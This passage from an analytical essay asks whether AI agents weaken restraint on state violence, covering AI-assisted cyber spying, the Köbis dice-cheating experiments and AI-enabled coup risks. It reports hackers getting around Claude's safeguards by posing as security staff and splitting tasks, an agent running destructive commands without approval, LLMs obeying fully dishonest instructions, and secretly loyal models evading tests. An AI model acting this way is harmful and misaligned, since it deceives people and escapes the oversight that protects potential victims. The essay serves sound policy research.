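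These cases show that agents let attackers do more, but not that governments have become more willing to attack. China and Russia would presumably have spied on the CIA and on Ukrainian ministries anyway, so agents probably replaced human work there. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a break-in at Tajikistan's national railway by a group with suspected links to Kazakhstan. This is a better candidate for an attack that would not have happened without agents. Yet one railway employee's password also opened a platform that held thousands of Defence Ministry documents, so the railway may have been a valuable target all along. Researchers have not established that the group works for the Kazakh government.

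Total counts of exploited flaws don't settle the question either. Google found that attackers exploited 22 previously unknown software flaws in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. But the count includes flaws exploited by criminals, and AI makes such flaws easier to find. Agents may be giving attackers a new ability, as cheap drones did for rebels, rather than changing how they use an old one.

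Agents could increase attackers' risk of exposure. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that makes tools for cyberattacks, told reporters that hackers who use such agents gain speed but are "trading off on stealth". The group that broke into the Tajik railway left a server open to the internet, with records of how it had used its agent. But Anthropic warns that a sophisticated attack no longer indicates a well-resourced state, because a lone hacker can now carry one out. Victims may therefore notice more attacks but find it harder to identify who ordered them.

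More intrusions also create more chances for a mistake. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* describes how a state could misread spying as preparation for an attack and strike first. The agent in the railway case could run some potentially destructive commands without asking its operator. If an agent like that shut down a rival's trains during a crisis, the rival might retaliate for something no leader had chosen to do. Healey and Singh think AI could also calm cyber conflict by helping defenders find and fix flaws, but they are unsure which effect will be larger.

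### Asking a machine to cheat

Guilt is harder to measure than staff time, but psychologists can study it through small acts of dishonesty. For *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. They paid one cent for each point reported, so an honest participant would earn about 35 cents and one who reported a six every time would earn 60.

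The first experiment divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported its own rolls, and the others instructed a machine to report for them.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant specified | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each result | 95% |
| A machine following rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | One of three sets of examples, from honest to always reporting a six | About 50% |
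| A machine pursuing a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating, because they can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. They had to identify honest participants differently in each group, but the main results also held when they compared the numbers reported. A second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same percentages among those who delegated.

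The results were different when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they usually do with today's agents. When 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI agent, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that participants asked the AI for more. The vagueness of the instructions seems to have mattered more than whether a machine would follow them.

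When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report the rolls honestly, even though they would have earned more by complying.

More obedient agents can therefore increase cheating even if nobody asks for more of it. Roughly 15% of the instructions asked for full cheating. If human agents obeyed half of these requests (a figure chosen only for illustration), 100 instructions would lead to seven or eight cases of full cheating. Agents that obeyed 98% of them would produce almost 15.

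Warnings against dishonesty made the models less likely to follow dishonest instructions. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each instruction. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded to warnings much more readily than the others. All four are now old, so these rates may not hold for current agents. The team repeated the comparison with a tax evasion task, in which cheating harmed others, and again found machines more willing than people to follow fully dishonest instructions.

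These results are weak evidence about violence. Cheating fully on the dice earned participants about 25 cents more than honesty, and the money came from a research budget. Most people object far more strongly to killing than to cheating for 25 cents, so how readily they cheat may tell us little about a rule they would hardly ever break. The participants also acted alone and in private, while a government's decision to attack passes through advisers, officers and lawyers.

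Leaders also had ways to distance themselves from violence long before AI. A minister who wants a militia commander dead can tell a general to "deal with the problem" without saying how. Replacing the general's soldiers with machines may do little to reduce the minister's guilt. It could matter more for officers who would otherwise have to give detailed orders, and for the soldiers who might have refused them.

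### When nobody can refuse

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal does not always prevent the use of force. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the leadership removed him and the army cleared Tiananmen Square under other commanders.

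Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check. Even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If AI systems could do that work, a leader would no longer need those people's consent. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers:

- Institutions could give their leaders AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
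- Someone who builds or modifies a system could give it a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

*AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a longer report, is about future AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It names heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and says one could happen even in an established democracy.

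With a less capable system, a government could still need fewer people to carry out repression. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of 16 million. Much of their work was reading, listening and keeping files, which language models can now do. Anthropic's 2026 report already includes cases of surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

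Replacing many people with copies of one model can also make it less likely that a refusal stops an order. Suppose an order to fire on a crowd goes to five commanders and fails if any of them refuses. If each has an 80% chance of obeying and they decide independently, the chance that all five obey is 33%. Five copies of a model with the same 80% chance would tend to make the same decision, so the chance that all five obey could be close to 80%. Real commanders influence one another too, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but an order given to the copies would still depend on far fewer separate judgments.

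That similarity could also strengthen refusal, because a model that reliably rejects illegal orders would reject them everywhere. Human soldiers have carried out many massacres, and armies have overthrown many elected governments. Machines that followed the law over any commander's orders could be a better safeguard than the soldiers they replaced.

The people who give AI agents orders may also control them. In the 2025 spying campaign, the hackers got around Claude's training by posing as employees of a security company and splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Others can choose a model with weaker limits or run one on their own computers, where no outside company can cut them off. A government can also change a model's training or put pressure on the company that makes it. The American government and Anthropic have been in dispute over limits on military use.

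The records that agents leave could also restrain a leader, but only if someone independent can read them and act on them. An agent's instructions could be stored automatically, whereas a soldier who receives an illegal order by word of mouth may have no proof of it. Anthropic could reconstruct the spying campaign and ban the accounts involved because the hackers used its service. A government that runs its own models can delete or classify the logs, and after a successful coup there may be no court willing to look at them.

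People also still control today's agents and keep them running. Even in the spying campaign, someone had to approve each major step. These people can refuse, but there are fewer of them. If an operation that took ten hackers now takes two, a leader has only two people to persuade or replace. A commenter on the LessWrong (an online forum) version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that a person who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because people couldn't easily control it while seizing power. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but an overconfident one might go ahead and lose control of the AI.

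### How this compares with drones

The evidence about drones offers a partial guide to each of these changes.

| | What is similar to drones | What is different | What would show weaker restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Lower costs make minor targets worth attacking | The attackers were already safe, so the saving is mostly in labour | A government attacks targets that it had rejected as not worth the staff time, although their value has not changed |
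| Delegation | A machine stands between the person giving the order and the harm | The experiments involve small sums, and leaders already delegate violence | People order more serious harm through an AI agent than through a human agent, when both would get the same result |
| Refusal | Fewer people take part, so fewer can object | Drones still need crews and analysts, and the targets of repression may be a government's own citizens | Machines carry out orders that soldiers or police have refused |

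The best evidence on cyber operations, as on drones, would come from internal records. Without them, researchers could adapt Lin-Greenberg's question about the chemical weapons factory. They could describe the same break-in, with the same chances of success and exposure, to two groups of officials, telling one group that it would occupy ten hackers for a month and the other that AI agents would do it in a day. If more officials in the second group approved, the saving in labour would be one likely reason.

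A stronger delegation experiment would let participants harm another person, for example by taking money the person had earned. It should record both what participants ask for and what their agents do, since the dice experiments showed that agents can differ in obedience even when given the same requests.

Evidence about refusal will be the hardest to collect in time to act on it. Coups are rare, and the first clear case of machines obeying orders that soldiers had refused might be a successful coup. Researchers could look for earlier signs, such as a government requiring its police to use AI models that cannot refuse orders, or reducing the number of officials who must approve force against its own citizens.
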